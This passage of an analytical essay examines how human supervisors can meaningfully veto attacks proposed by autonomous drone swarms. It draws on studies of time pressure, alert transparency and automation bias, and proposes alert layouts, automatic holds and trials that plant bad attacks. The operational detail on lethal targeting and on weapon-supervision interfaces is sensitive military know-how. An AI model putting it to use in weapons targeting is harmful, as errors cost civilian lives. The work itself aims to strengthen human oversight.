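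The supervisor's task is easier in other ways. A driver has to choose how to steer and brake and then do it, while a supervisor only has to decide whether to press a button. Most of the motorway clips required attention to cars in front, behind and on both sides, but an alert can put everything the swarm has found on one screen. A supervisor can also stop looking after seeing one reason to stop the attack, such as a red cross on the side of the truck.

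Driving research can show roughly how long people take to look up, find the objects in a moving scene and recover from inattention, but not how often they would notice in that time that "military truck" is the wrong label. To measure that, researchers have to give people a machine's recommendation and see how they respond.

### Less time to question a machine's advice

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a program's choice between two uncrewed vehicles, in a task like the one described earlier. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate and reported a higher workload.

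The researchers also varied the program's transparency. Higher transparency improved accuracy, but it didn't reduce the loss caused by time pressure. As an invented example, if people get 80 per cent of decisions right in 25 seconds and 74 per cent in 12, a more transparent display might raise these figures to 84 and 78 per cent. The display helps at either speed, but cutting the time still lowers accuracy by six percentage points. A designer who shortens a veto window therefore can't assume that a better explanation will make up for the lost accuracy.

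Even the shorter limit in this experiment, 12 seconds, is twice the busy supervisor's six. Further tests would have to show whether accuracy falls steadily below 12 seconds or drops sharply at some point because people stop reading the explanation. The task had no moving target, and as in the earlier experiments, running out of time didn't set off an attack. Time pressure also affected drone operators' performance and workload in *Effect of time pressure and target uncertainty on human operator* (2016), so the loss isn't limited to choosing between vehicles on a map.

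An experiment by Salatino, Prével and colleagues, in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, comes closer to the supervisor's job. Military participants played drone operators and had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch an attack, with or without advice from an AI. They had to consider the enemies present and the risk to allies, civilians and infrastructure. Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter limit to make people rely more on the AI. To adapt the design to a veto, researchers would have to let the attack proceed whenever a participant didn't respond. They could then separate the bad attacks that participants examined and wrongly allowed from those that went ahead because time ran out.

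### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a five-second minimum for human decisions. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission demanded it, but would have to notify Congress, and the law would exempt defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, that they keep gaining awareness until about seven seconds, and that extra time then helps less and less. It cites the motorway experiment and a Canadian study of combat identification.

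The motorway experiment gives some support to the three-second figure, because participants improved markedly between 1 and 3 seconds. It gives little support to the rest, partly because Lu and colleagues didn't test five seconds. The gains between 3 and 7 seconds were small on every measure in the table, while those between 7 and 12 were all medium-sized, the opposite of diminishing returns. For relative speeds, the largest gain in the table came after 12 seconds. Lu and colleagues also conclude that no single warning time suits every situation, because the time people need depends heavily on how complex the traffic is.

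The evidence for an upper limit has little to do with decision time. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* says that delays of roughly ten seconds in position updates made combat identification significantly less effective, and treats this as the point beyond which waiting can do real harm. In Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011), however, the ten seconds were the age of the data on a map. Volunteers in a simulator guarded a checkpoint and shot at figures they took to be enemies, using a hand-held map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. When the dots lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers, the volunteers shot significantly more friends, though they still engaged over 90 per cent of the enemies. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary and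 didn't analyse how long people took to decide.

The Canadian result is a good reason to keep updating an alert's pictures and positions while the supervisor decides. If they freeze when the alert appears, a supervisor who decides at the end of the ten-second window is using data at least as old as the data on the delayed map. The study also casts some doubt on printing the data's age on the screen, because volunteers shot about as many friends after being told about the delay as before. They always did the block without a warning first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Still, drawing a circle around the patrol's last position, growing to 360 m after four minutes, might work better than relying on the supervisor to work out how far the soldiers could have walked.

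A bigger weakness of the proposal is how it counts time. ARI wants five seconds to pass between the machine's recommendation and the attack. If the count starts when the swarm sends the alert and stops when an order can no longer take effect, the ready supervisor has two and a half seconds to look and judge and the busy one has one second, both below the group's own three-second minimum. If the count stops at impact, the swarm could send its alert about the truck five seconds before hitting it, when the drone no longer accepts orders. That reading would defeat the group's clear aim of giving people time to decide, but the law would need to exclude it explicitly. A better rule would count only the time from when the alert appears on the screen to the last moment the supervisor can start reaching for the button.

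Americans for Responsible Innovation also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless, because the operator can't process and override a recommendation in time. Five seconds seems well inside that range. The group cites a Patriot missile crew that shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003, when less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. That crew didn't have enough time with the information on its screen, but the case doesn't establish that nobody can stop an attack in nine seconds. The radiograph results suggest that people can spot an obvious problem much faster.

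The group answers the objection partly by describing five seconds as a minimum. It says the rule wouldn't have fixed the Patriot problem by itself, and that commanders could require longer windows where there are many civilians or the target is hard to identify. As a minimum, the proposal is useful because it would exclude designs that give a person only one or two seconds, which the driving studies suggest leads to serious failures. The danger is that designers will build to the legal minimum and call the result human control, although none of the cited research shows that a supervisor can check a target in five seconds.

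### What the supervisor knows beforehand

A supervisor who has watched the farm for an hour already knows where the buildings are and which tractor belongs there, so when the alert appears, they mainly have to look for changes. Someone who has never seen the place must first work out what is road, yard or barn. In the takeover study, drivers who had been in control throughout noticed more hazards than those who had just looked up. In the motorway experiment, errors in judging distance and speed were smaller among people who drove more often.

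A swarm could show the supervisor a possible target before the veto window opens. If the drone first detects the truck at 1,200 m, it needs 40 seconds to reach the 400 m point. At 1,200 m the truck is only about five pixels across, too few to identify it, but the supervisor can learn the surroundings from the wide view or an earlier picture of the farm. The supervisor could then spend the ten-second veto window on the truck and anyone who has appeared nearby. But most detections won't lead to an attack, and a supervisor who studies every one may be looking at the wrong road when a real alert arrives.

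Practice before the mission can also help. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that training can speed up intuitive responses to a point, but not deliberate reasoning. Devitt therefore proposes that people do that reasoning in advance and record it in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. For fast systems, commanders and experts would run simulations slowly enough to consider each decision, and for swarms they would test many situations and use the results to write guidance.

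For the truck, such preparation could settle what a supervisor should do if a civilian car approaches or if "ambulance" is the second most likely label. A rule such as "pause if any car is within 100 m" lets the supervisor make one quick check instead of weighing the options for several seconds. But people can prepare only for situations they think of, and the supervisor still has to notice the car.

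Familiarity can also mislead a supervisor. Someone who has seen an empty farmyard all morning may glance at the new picture and miss a person now standing by the wall. Showing the earlier picture beside the current one would make the change easier to find, though it would take a few more eye fixations. If several supervisors share a swarm, software can record which areas each has been watching and send the alert about the truck to the one who knows the farm, provided that person isn't already dealing with another attack.

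## Explanations, order and omissions in the alert

A busy supervisor who divides six seconds evenly between pictures and text can read about 12 words. Those words could describe the swarm's plan, the basis for classifying the truck as military, or the expected harm from the attack, but not all three in full.

### Aims, reasons and expected results

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, provides a common way of sorting this information. It divides what a display can reveal about an autonomous machine into three levels, adapted from a theory of situation awareness in which people first notice what is around them, then understand what those things mean together, and finally predict what will happen next.

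| Level | What it covers | Line for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | The machine's current state, goals and proposed action | "Attack truck on farm road in 20 s" |
| 2. Reasons | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | "Military: roof hatch" |
| 3. Expected results | Likely consequences, chance of success and how uncertain these are | "Truck destroyed; fragments may reach farmhouse" |

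A display can be useful without showing all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome.

For the truck, this would remove the reason, which is the most useful line because the supervisor can compare it with the picture. If the classifier has mistaken a farm truck for a military one, the lines on aims and expected results read exactly as they would for a real military truck. The aim is easier to omit, because marks around the truck and a countdown can convey it without words.

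Chen and colleagues also advise designers of military displays to present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. That may suit a commander choosing between plans. But a supervisor with a veto is looking for a reason to stop, and "97% chance of correct target" makes the other 3% easy to overlook, so the alert should state the chance of a wrong target.

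### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Several experiments have tested such explanations on people managing unmanned vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) studied how the level of transparency affected performance, trust and workload. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) also looked at response times, in a task where people defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) reports that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust.

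Overall performance can improve only because people accept more good advice, which doesn't help a supervisor stop bad attacks. The students in the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, described earlier, improved in this way.

An explanation might even discourage people from checking. A supervisor who reads "roof hatch" may feel that somebody has already looked for one. If the classifier has mistaken a farm truck's ventilation cover for a hatch, the explanation makes the mistake more convincing. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured how often people verified the machine's advice, which is useful to know for veto systems, as well as how accurately and quickly they decided.

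Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, counted the two kinds of error separately. In the first of two experiments, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city. A program called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones because messages from command contained newer information than RoboLeader had. They also had to look for threats in the vehicles' camera images and answer questions from command.

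One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report in hours. In the second experiment, another 60 people also received information about conditions on the suggested route, and the explanations covered both routes. The last two columns of the table apply the error rates to a swarm that announces 100 attacks, ten of them bad.

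| What participants saw | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Good advice rejected (of 12) | Bad attacks stopped (of 10) | Sound attacks stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current route only** | | | | |
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 4.6 | 6 |
| With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 8.1 | 8 |
| With reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 5.6 | 6 |
| **Both routes** | | | | |
| Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 | 8.3 | 28 |
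| With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 8.5 | 29 |
| With reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 7.5 | 23 |

In the first experiment, adding a short reason reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations by almost two thirds, with little change in how often they rejected good ones. This is the opposite of the students' result, probably because Wright's participants could compare the reason with independent information. Someone who reads "dense fog" can remember a message saying that the fog has cleared, but a recommendation without a reason is harder to connect with that message.

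Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. Wright chose this detail as an example of information that a designer might provide but a user wouldn't know how to use. A participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether fog lasts that long. In the Canadian checkpoint study, too, telling volunteers that their map was ten seconds out of date didn't reduce the number of friends they shot. An alert should therefore tell the supervisor what the age of the data means. "Patrol may be beside truck" is more useful than "patrol 300 m away, 4 min ago".

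Colour might also help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which green, yellow and red showed how much the reliability of information had been reduced by factors such as its age. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people with this display than among those without it.

When participants had information on both routes, they accepted little wrong advice even if it came without a reason, and the differences between the three groups were no longer statistically significant. But they rejected about three or more times as much good advice as in the first experiment. They also took 11 or 12 seconds to respond to wrong recommendations, up from about eight, which is already longer than the busy supervisor has.

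The best display depends on how much worse a missed veto is than a needless one. If it is nineteen times as bad, the short reason in the first experiment gives the lowest total harm, at about 44 units (1.9 × 19 + 8), against 57 for the short reason in the second. Once a missed veto is more than about 50 times as bad, the extra information gives the lowest total harm, despite the needless vetoes. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants.

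Wright also found that participants in the first experiment who saw the short reason rated RoboLeader lowest for usability and trust, although they accepted wrong advice least often. So even if showing uncertainty may reduce trust, as Stowers and colleagues suggest, that isn't necessarily a reason to hide it. Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since people who learn that a machine is unreliable ought to trust it less.

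Inattention was less risky in the convoy task than it would be with a veto. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and if they did, the simulation paused until they decided. If they didn't, the suggestion was treated as rejected and the convoy kept to its original route, whereas with a veto the attack goes ahead if the supervisor doesn't respond.

### Explaining only when the machine is unsure

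A designer could save the supervisor reading time by giving a full explanation only when the machine's confidence is low. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried this on an interface for search-and-rescue drones. Their first version explained every autonomous action in a large box. Of the 26 students who saw it, 83 per cent couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at once.

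In the revised version, the box appeared only if the drone's confidence was below a set threshold. Otherwise, the user saw two short phrases beside the drone on the map, naming the event and the drone's response, such as mist and flying lower. A coloured border also drew attention to that drone's video.

The researchers then showed simulated missions of about 90 seconds to 78 people without drone experience, who watched one video each, and to seven experts, who watched all five. In two of the videos, one drone reported mist that didn't exist while another correctly detected a person. Among the inexperienced viewers, 64 per cent understood both drones' actions when the explanations were short and 48 per cent when they were detailed. Each video had about 16 inexperienced viewers, so the difference is two or three people, but it fits their most common comment, that things were happening too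 fast.

Viewers could understand what a drone was doing without noticing that it was wrong. When a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, 87.5 per cent of the inexperienced viewers knew what it was doing. Yet on average they answered only 23 per cent of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a video in which a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experts believed there really was a person. Most of the inexperienced viewers had looked at the drone's video or wanted to, but many found it hard to recognise objects in it.

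Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the videos with correct and incorrect drones showed different events, and no group worked without explanations. The comparison between short and detailed explanations is better evidence, since both videos showed the same kinds of event. Viewers answered 39.5 per cent of the questions correctly with short explanations and 32 per cent with detailed ones.

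The bigger problem with selective explanation is that it leaves out detail when the machine is wrong but has high confidence. In the video with short explanations, the drone had high confidence about the mist, so the interface left out the detailed box, and only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake. Suppose a swarm sends 1,000 alerts, 900 with confidence above the threshold and 100 below it. If 2 per cent of the labels above the threshold and 15 per cent of those below it are wrong, there are 18 wrong labels above and 15 below. More than half of the wrong labels would therefore reach the supervisor with the shorter explanation.

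Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving more detail about actions with serious consequences. That works for a rescue team, where following a possible victim matters more than flying lower in mist. But any attack could kill someone, so every alert would need a full explanation, which would overload the supervisor again. It would be better to give every alert the same short layout and fill it with the most important facts about that attack. The alert should show the picture and the most likely labelling error even when the classifier's confidence is 99 per cent.

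### One swarm or hundreds of dots

Showing every drone can also overload a supervisor. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays of four simulated swarms with 200 drones each. Each swarm had to find the best of several sites and move there, and a human could tell it to investigate a site, abandon a site or make a decision.

One display showed all 800 drones as coloured dots. The other showed each swarm as a rectangle with four sections, one each for drones that were searching, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving to it. Each section grew brighter as the number of drones in that state rose. Twenty-eight people used each display.

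| | Individual drones | Swarm as one symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% |
| Best site chosen by the swarm without a human | 74% | 75% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Average time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |

On average, people who saw the individual drones hardly improved on the swarm's own choices, while those who saw the symbols improved on them considerably. The groups came from different universities, so the display may not explain the whole difference. But people using the symbols were also more likely to make a swarm abandon the best site, and they reported higher mental demand. They opened so many windows with exact figures that their screens were slightly more cluttered than those with 800 dots.

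A supervisor deciding about the truck doesn't need to see the other drones in the swarm. The alert can treat the drones attacking the truck as one unit and show a single mark, countdown and stop button. But this could hide a drone that has become separated from the others. In the experiment, some drones that got lost when their swarm moved kept investigating sites that a human had told the swarm to abandon, because the order never reached them. Users may have found this confusing, and Roundtree and colleagues suggest reporting no support for a site as soon as someone orders the swarm to abandon it, or removing lost drones from the display after a while.

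In an armed swarm, either change could be disastrous. The screen might show that the attack on the truck had stopped while a drone that hadn't received the order was still flying towards it. After a veto, the display should therefore show how many drones have confirmed that they stopped, such as "1 of 2 stopped".

### Fields that hold the attack

If information about the truck is missing or out of date, the swarm should hold the attack automatically. During a hold, the drone circles where it can still receive orders, the veto window doesn't start, and the supervisor's silence doesn't count as permission. An automatic hold is better than a warning because the convoy and checkpoint experiments give little reason to think that people will respond correctly to the age of data in a few seconds.

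The commander can set the limits before launch, and some of them follow from earlier figures. If there is a 15 per cent chance each hour that someone returns to the empty farmhouse, the chance that it is occupied after *t* hours is 1 − 0.85^*t*, which reaches 5 per cent after about 19 minutes. If 5 per cent is the most the commander will accept, the swarm must hold off the attack when the last look at the house is more than about 19 minutes old.

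The limit on the age of the patrol's position depends on walking speed. Soldiers 300 m from the truck who walk at 1.5 m a second need 173 seconds to come within 40 m of it, the warhead's danger radius. The drone takes 20 seconds to reach the truck, so the patrol's position must be no more than 153 seconds old when the alert appears.

| Field | Hold the attack if | Truck at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Live picture | It is more than 2 s old | Up to date |
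| Target | The chance of a wrong target is above 5% | 32–72%: hold |
| Farmhouse | The last look is more than 19 min old | 40 min: hold |
| Patrol | Its position is more than 153 s old | 240 s: hold |
| Permitted area | The chance that the truck is outside is above 1% | 4%: hold |
| Protected sites | There is no data, or the last review is over a year old | Reviewed in 2021: hold |
| Supervisor | Another alert is already open on the screen | None open |

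The two-second and one-year limits are design judgments, and a commander might choose others. At 50 km/h, the truck would move 28 m in two seconds, so a much older picture could show it in the wrong place. The last rule keeps one person from facing twenty running veto windows at once, but it makes some drones wait.

At 14:10, five of the seven fields would put the attack on hold. The supervisor would see "Held: patrol may be beside truck" and could ask for a new position, with no risk of the attack going ahead in the meantime. If the drone ran short of battery, it would have to leave.

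Holds could be frequent. If each field were satisfactory 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 48 per cent of proposed attacks would reach a veto window without a delay. Commanders would then face pressure to relax the limits, and some trucks would escape while the drones circled. Even so, relaxing a limit openly before a mission is better than letting an attack go ahead because a supervisor didn't notice that the data was old.

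### The ten-second alert

Suppose the drone circles for six minutes. The patrol reports that it is now 900 m away, and staff find no protected site in new images of the area. Another drone looks at the farmhouse and photographs the truck from the side. The clearer view lowers the chance of a wrong target to 3 per cent, even allowing for civilian traffic, and new measurements lower the chance that the truck is outside the permitted area to 1 per cent. All seven fields are now within their limits, so the swarm can announce the attack.

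A full alert might read:

> Drones 7 and 9 will hit the marked truck in 20 s and can be stopped only in the next 10 s.  
> The truck was targeted because a roof hatch and army plate are visible from the side. There is a 3% chance that it is the wrong target, most likely an ambulance.  
> The attack is expected to destroy the truck, and fragments may reach the farmhouse. Nobody was seen outside 1 min ago. Whether anyone is inside is unknown; if it is occupied, 4–20 people are there.  
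> The plan assumes the road is closed, but two cars have passed since noon. It also assumes the residents have left, which is not confirmed.  
> The closest limit is the edge of the permitted area. The truck is 30 m inside it, with a 1% chance of being outside.  
> The attack can wait 8 min.

At four words a second, this takes about 20 seconds to read, twice the length of the veto window. The version that appears first has to be much shorter:

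> House: inside unknown, 0–20 people
>
> Wrong target 3%: ambulance?
>
> Military: roof hatch

These 12 words take three seconds to read, which leaves a busy supervisor another three seconds, enough for about ten eye fixations on the pictures. Corner marks and a countdown replace the plan. A small arrow in the close picture points to the roof hatch, and a ring in the wide picture shows which part of the farm the fragments could reach.

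The alert should show the pictures in the same box as the words. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang moved the relevant video frames into their explanation box after one of the students complained that the information was scattered, and some later viewers used those frames instead of searching the video. On average, their viewers could report about four details correctly, however many events there were. The short alert is therefore limited to four details: the countdown, the house, the possible ambulance and the hatch. That limit comes from a small study of people watching recordings, so a force should test it with its own supervisors.

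The strongest evidence for including "roof hatch" is the first convoy experiment, in which participants accepted wrong advice much less often when it came with a brief reason. The benefit may not apply here, because those participants could compare the reason with messages from command, while the supervisor has only the picture and whatever they already know about local trucks. If the hatch is too small to see in the close picture, the line should give other evidence for the label, or the attack should wait.

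The order of the lines is a design judgment that nobody appears to have tested in a veto system. The two possible reasons to stop come first because the window may close before the supervisor finishes reading. The reason to attack comes last, which may also give the supervisor a chance to look at the truck before reading that it is military. Someone could test this order against the reverse by showing both to supervisors and counting the bad attacks they stop with each.

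Using words where a single symbol might be quicker is also a judgment. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a machine, and point out that it has a great many combinations to remember and that two very similar versions could mean different things. A simple ambulance symbol would be safer, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang generally prefer icons and animations to text.

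Two large buttons, "Stop" and "Wait", and a smaller one, "Details", are beside the text. Pressing "Details" opens the full alert and makes the drones circle, so that the attack can't go ahead while the supervisor is reading. This is also a design judgment. People in the swarm experiment constantly opened extra windows, and supervisors who did the same would delay many sound attacks. If that happened often, the designers could find out which detail people kept looking for and consider moving it to the short version.

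Before launch, the supervisor should learn such things as the military value of enemy trucks, the choice of warhead, the commander's limit on civilian harm, the limits that trigger a hold, and what each button does. The alert then doesn't have to explain them, but it can include any that change during the mission. If the commander lowers the value of trucks at noon because a ceasefire is close, the 14:16 alert should say so, even if another line has to move to the details.

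If the supervisor presses "Stop", the text changes to "Stopping: 0 of 2 drones", then "1 of 2" and finally "Stopped: 2 of 2". If the display stays at "1 of 2", the supervisor can press again, and the swarm should keep repeating the order through every drone that can reach the missing one.

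## Whether the display supports judgment or only reassures

Suppose a force replaces its old alert with the 12-word version, and its supervisors then veto about half as many attacks. The new alert may be helping them block fewer sound attacks, or its tidy layout may only make them feel that somebody has already checked the truck. To find out which, the force has to count separately the sound attacks and the bad attacks that its supervisors veto.

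### Judging better or objecting less

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, separates the two explanations. It assumes that every alert leaves the supervisor with some amount of doubt, and that the supervisor vetoes when the doubt exceeds a personal limit. Bad attacks cause more doubt on average, but a sound attack can look odd and a bad one can look normal, so the two groups overlap. If the doubt in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the supervisor's decisions:

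d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of bad attacks that the supervisor vetoes, and F is the share of sound attacks that the supervisor vetoes. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the supervisor tells bad attacks from sound ones. It is zero when the supervisor vetoes the same share of both, and it grows as the supervisor gets better at telling them apart. Response bias, written c, measures how much doubt the supervisor needs before objecting. It is positive when the supervisor is reluctant to veto and negative when the supervisor vetoes readily.

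Suppose a supervisor using the old display vetoes 60 per cent of bad attacks and 20 per cent of sound ones. Then d′, which measures how well the supervisor tells bad attacks from sound ones, is 0.25 + 0.84, or 1.09, and c, which measures reluctance to veto, is 0.29. If the shares fall to 40 and 9 per cent with a new display, d′ is −0.25 + 1.34, which is still 1.09, but c rises to 0.80, so the supervisor vetoes less often without judging the attacks any better.

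The table adds two more displays and applies all four to 100 attacks, ten of them bad. A needless veto counts as one unit of harm and a missed veto as nineteen.

| Display | Bad attacks vetoed | Sound attacks vetoed | d′ | c | Correct decisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 78% | 94 |
| Reassuring | 40% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.80 | 86% | 122 |
| Alarming | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 62% | 74 |
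| Informative | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% | 56 |

The reassuring display leads to the highest share of correct decisions but also the most harm. Cancelling all 100 attacks would cause 90 units of harm, less than using either the old display or the reassuring one.

Objecting less can reduce harm when bad attacks are rare. If three attacks in 100 are bad, the old display leads to 42 units of harm and the reassuring one to 43, and if fewer are bad, the reassuring one leads to less. But a commander who wants fewer vetoes can tell supervisors to object less often without buying a new display, so only a higher d′ is evidence that the display has helped them judge.

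The measured d′ also falls when supervisors run out of time on some alerts. For example, a supervisor who vetoes 75 per cent of bad attacks and 25 per cent of sound ones when there is time to decide has a d′ of 1.35. If time runs out on one alert in five, those shares drop to 60 and 20 per cent, the same as with the old display. A trial can distinguish these alerts from deliberate approvals by adding a button marked "No objection", which records that the supervisor has reached a decision but has no effect on the attack.

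### Planting bad attacks

To calculate H, a force has to know which attacks were bad, so the organisers of a trial can plant bad ones. They build alerts from recordings made by real drones and include some in which the truck is actually an ambulance or a patrol is too close.

Such a trial tests the person and the display together, which most current tests don't do. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an analysis of AI targeting and the law of war, says that existing model tests show little about how systems behave in hierarchical settings under time pressure. It also says they don't adequately assess how people interact with AI under stress or over-rely on it.

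The organisers learn more if they vary where the evidence of the mistake appears.

| Planted mistake | Where the evidence is | Likely reason for a low veto rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross on the truck | In the close picture | Supervisors don't look at it or don't recognise it |
| Cars using a "closed" road | Only in the full alert, behind the "Details" button | The short alert leaves out something important |
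| Family in the farmhouse, with no outward sign and no warning in the alert | Nowhere | Nobody could catch it from this alert |

Because the attack near the hidden family looks the same as a sound attack, supervisors should veto it no more often. If they veto it more often, something in the simulation is giving the answer away, perhaps sharper pictures in the planted alerts.

The organisers can also test directly for reassurance by adding an empty phrase, such as "Analysis complete", to half of the alerts. If supervisors veto fewer attacks of both kinds when the phrase appears, it reassures them without giving them any information. Designers could test a green tick or a company logo in the same way.

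These trials have to be large. With ten bad attacks among 100 alerts, a measured d′ of 1.09 has a margin of error of about ±0.84, so the trial couldn't reliably distinguish the old display from the informative one. With 100 bad attacks among 1,000 alerts, the margin shrinks to about ±0.27. The organisers could split the alerts among several supervisors, but a good average might then hide one supervisor who misses almost everything.

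Planted mistakes are also more common than real ones should be. If one real attack in 200 is bad but the organisers make one in ten bad in the trial, the supervisors will expect mistakes and look harder for them. People tend to miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare, so the trial would probably overstate H. Planting mistakes at the real rate would take 20,000 alerts to produce 100 bad attacks.

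A force could continue the test during real missions by planting false alerts, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted alerts might keep supervisors attentive, but a supervisor who suspects that a strange alert is only a test may let a real attack run, and one who is busy with a false alert may miss a real one. The swarm would have to hold all real attacks while a planted alert was open, and notify the supervisor immediately afterwards that the alert was a test.

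The organisers can plant only the mistakes they think of. Before the Minab strike, they might not have thought of a school that a database had listed for ten years as part of a naval base. Investigations of real failures are therefore a good source of mistakes to plant. Even then, supervisors know that no one dies in a simulator, and nobody can say in advance whether they would be more or less careful in a war.

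### Cadets who saw wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In five of the ten rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

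In these easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to switch to the AI's wrong answer.

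Participants can also end up wrong without switching, because someone whose first answer is wrong has no reason to change it when the advice agrees. In practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. If they were just as accurate under time pressure, about 31 of every 100 answers would be wrong after wrong advice. Of these, 23 would have been wrong from the start and eight would be wrong because of a switch. For civilians, who scored 52 per cent in practice, little better than guessing, about 66 of every 100 answers would be wrong.

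Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets refused correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people discount correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. But they seem to count every round in which correct advice didn't change the answer, including those in which the participant was already right. The total supports this reading, because if 236 cadets each play five easier rounds and get AI advice in four ninths of them, there are about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 they counted. To measure how often people refuse correct advice, the researchers would have to count only the rounds in which it contradicted the participant.

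Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent with the other, while civilians hardly distinguished between them (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The two advisers were equally accurate, because the researchers had randomised both, so the description nearly doubled how often cadets changed their answers although it had no bearing on accuracy. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of sound judgment, and outside an experiment it usually would be. But the words "extensively tested" on an alert could affect trained supervisors in the same way, much as an impressive product description did in Spain and Bliss's study of confidence displays.

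Participants also answered before they saw any advice, so they had a judgment of their own to compare with it. With a veto alert, the supervisor sees "Military: roof hatch" at the same time as the truck, and may never form an independent opinion. The cadets therefore probably did better than they would have with a veto. A designer could show the pictures alone for two seconds before adding the text, but this would take a third of the busy supervisor's six seconds.

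Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't measure failures to act when nothing prompts a person to do so. In a veto system, that failure is the mistake that kills people. The researchers cite earlier findings that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor may therefore feel safer letting a bad attack run than risking wrongly stopping a good one, because stopping an attack is a visible act.

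### Pathologists with ten seconds

The cadets had just learned their task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts on work they already knew. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

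The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right in the first round switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell.

The AI reduced the experts' typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But of the 67 times the experts crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the AI, 38 made a correct answer wrong and only 29 corrected a mistake. A veto is also a yes-or-no decision, so a force that measured only how accurately its supervisors estimated the risk could miss a rise in wrong decisions.

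Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common. There were 19 among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it. But experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried, 0.54 against 0.48 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it, a statistically significant difference. Their average error in the reversals was also larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points against 19.4, but the errors varied so widely that chance could explain the difference between two groups of 19.

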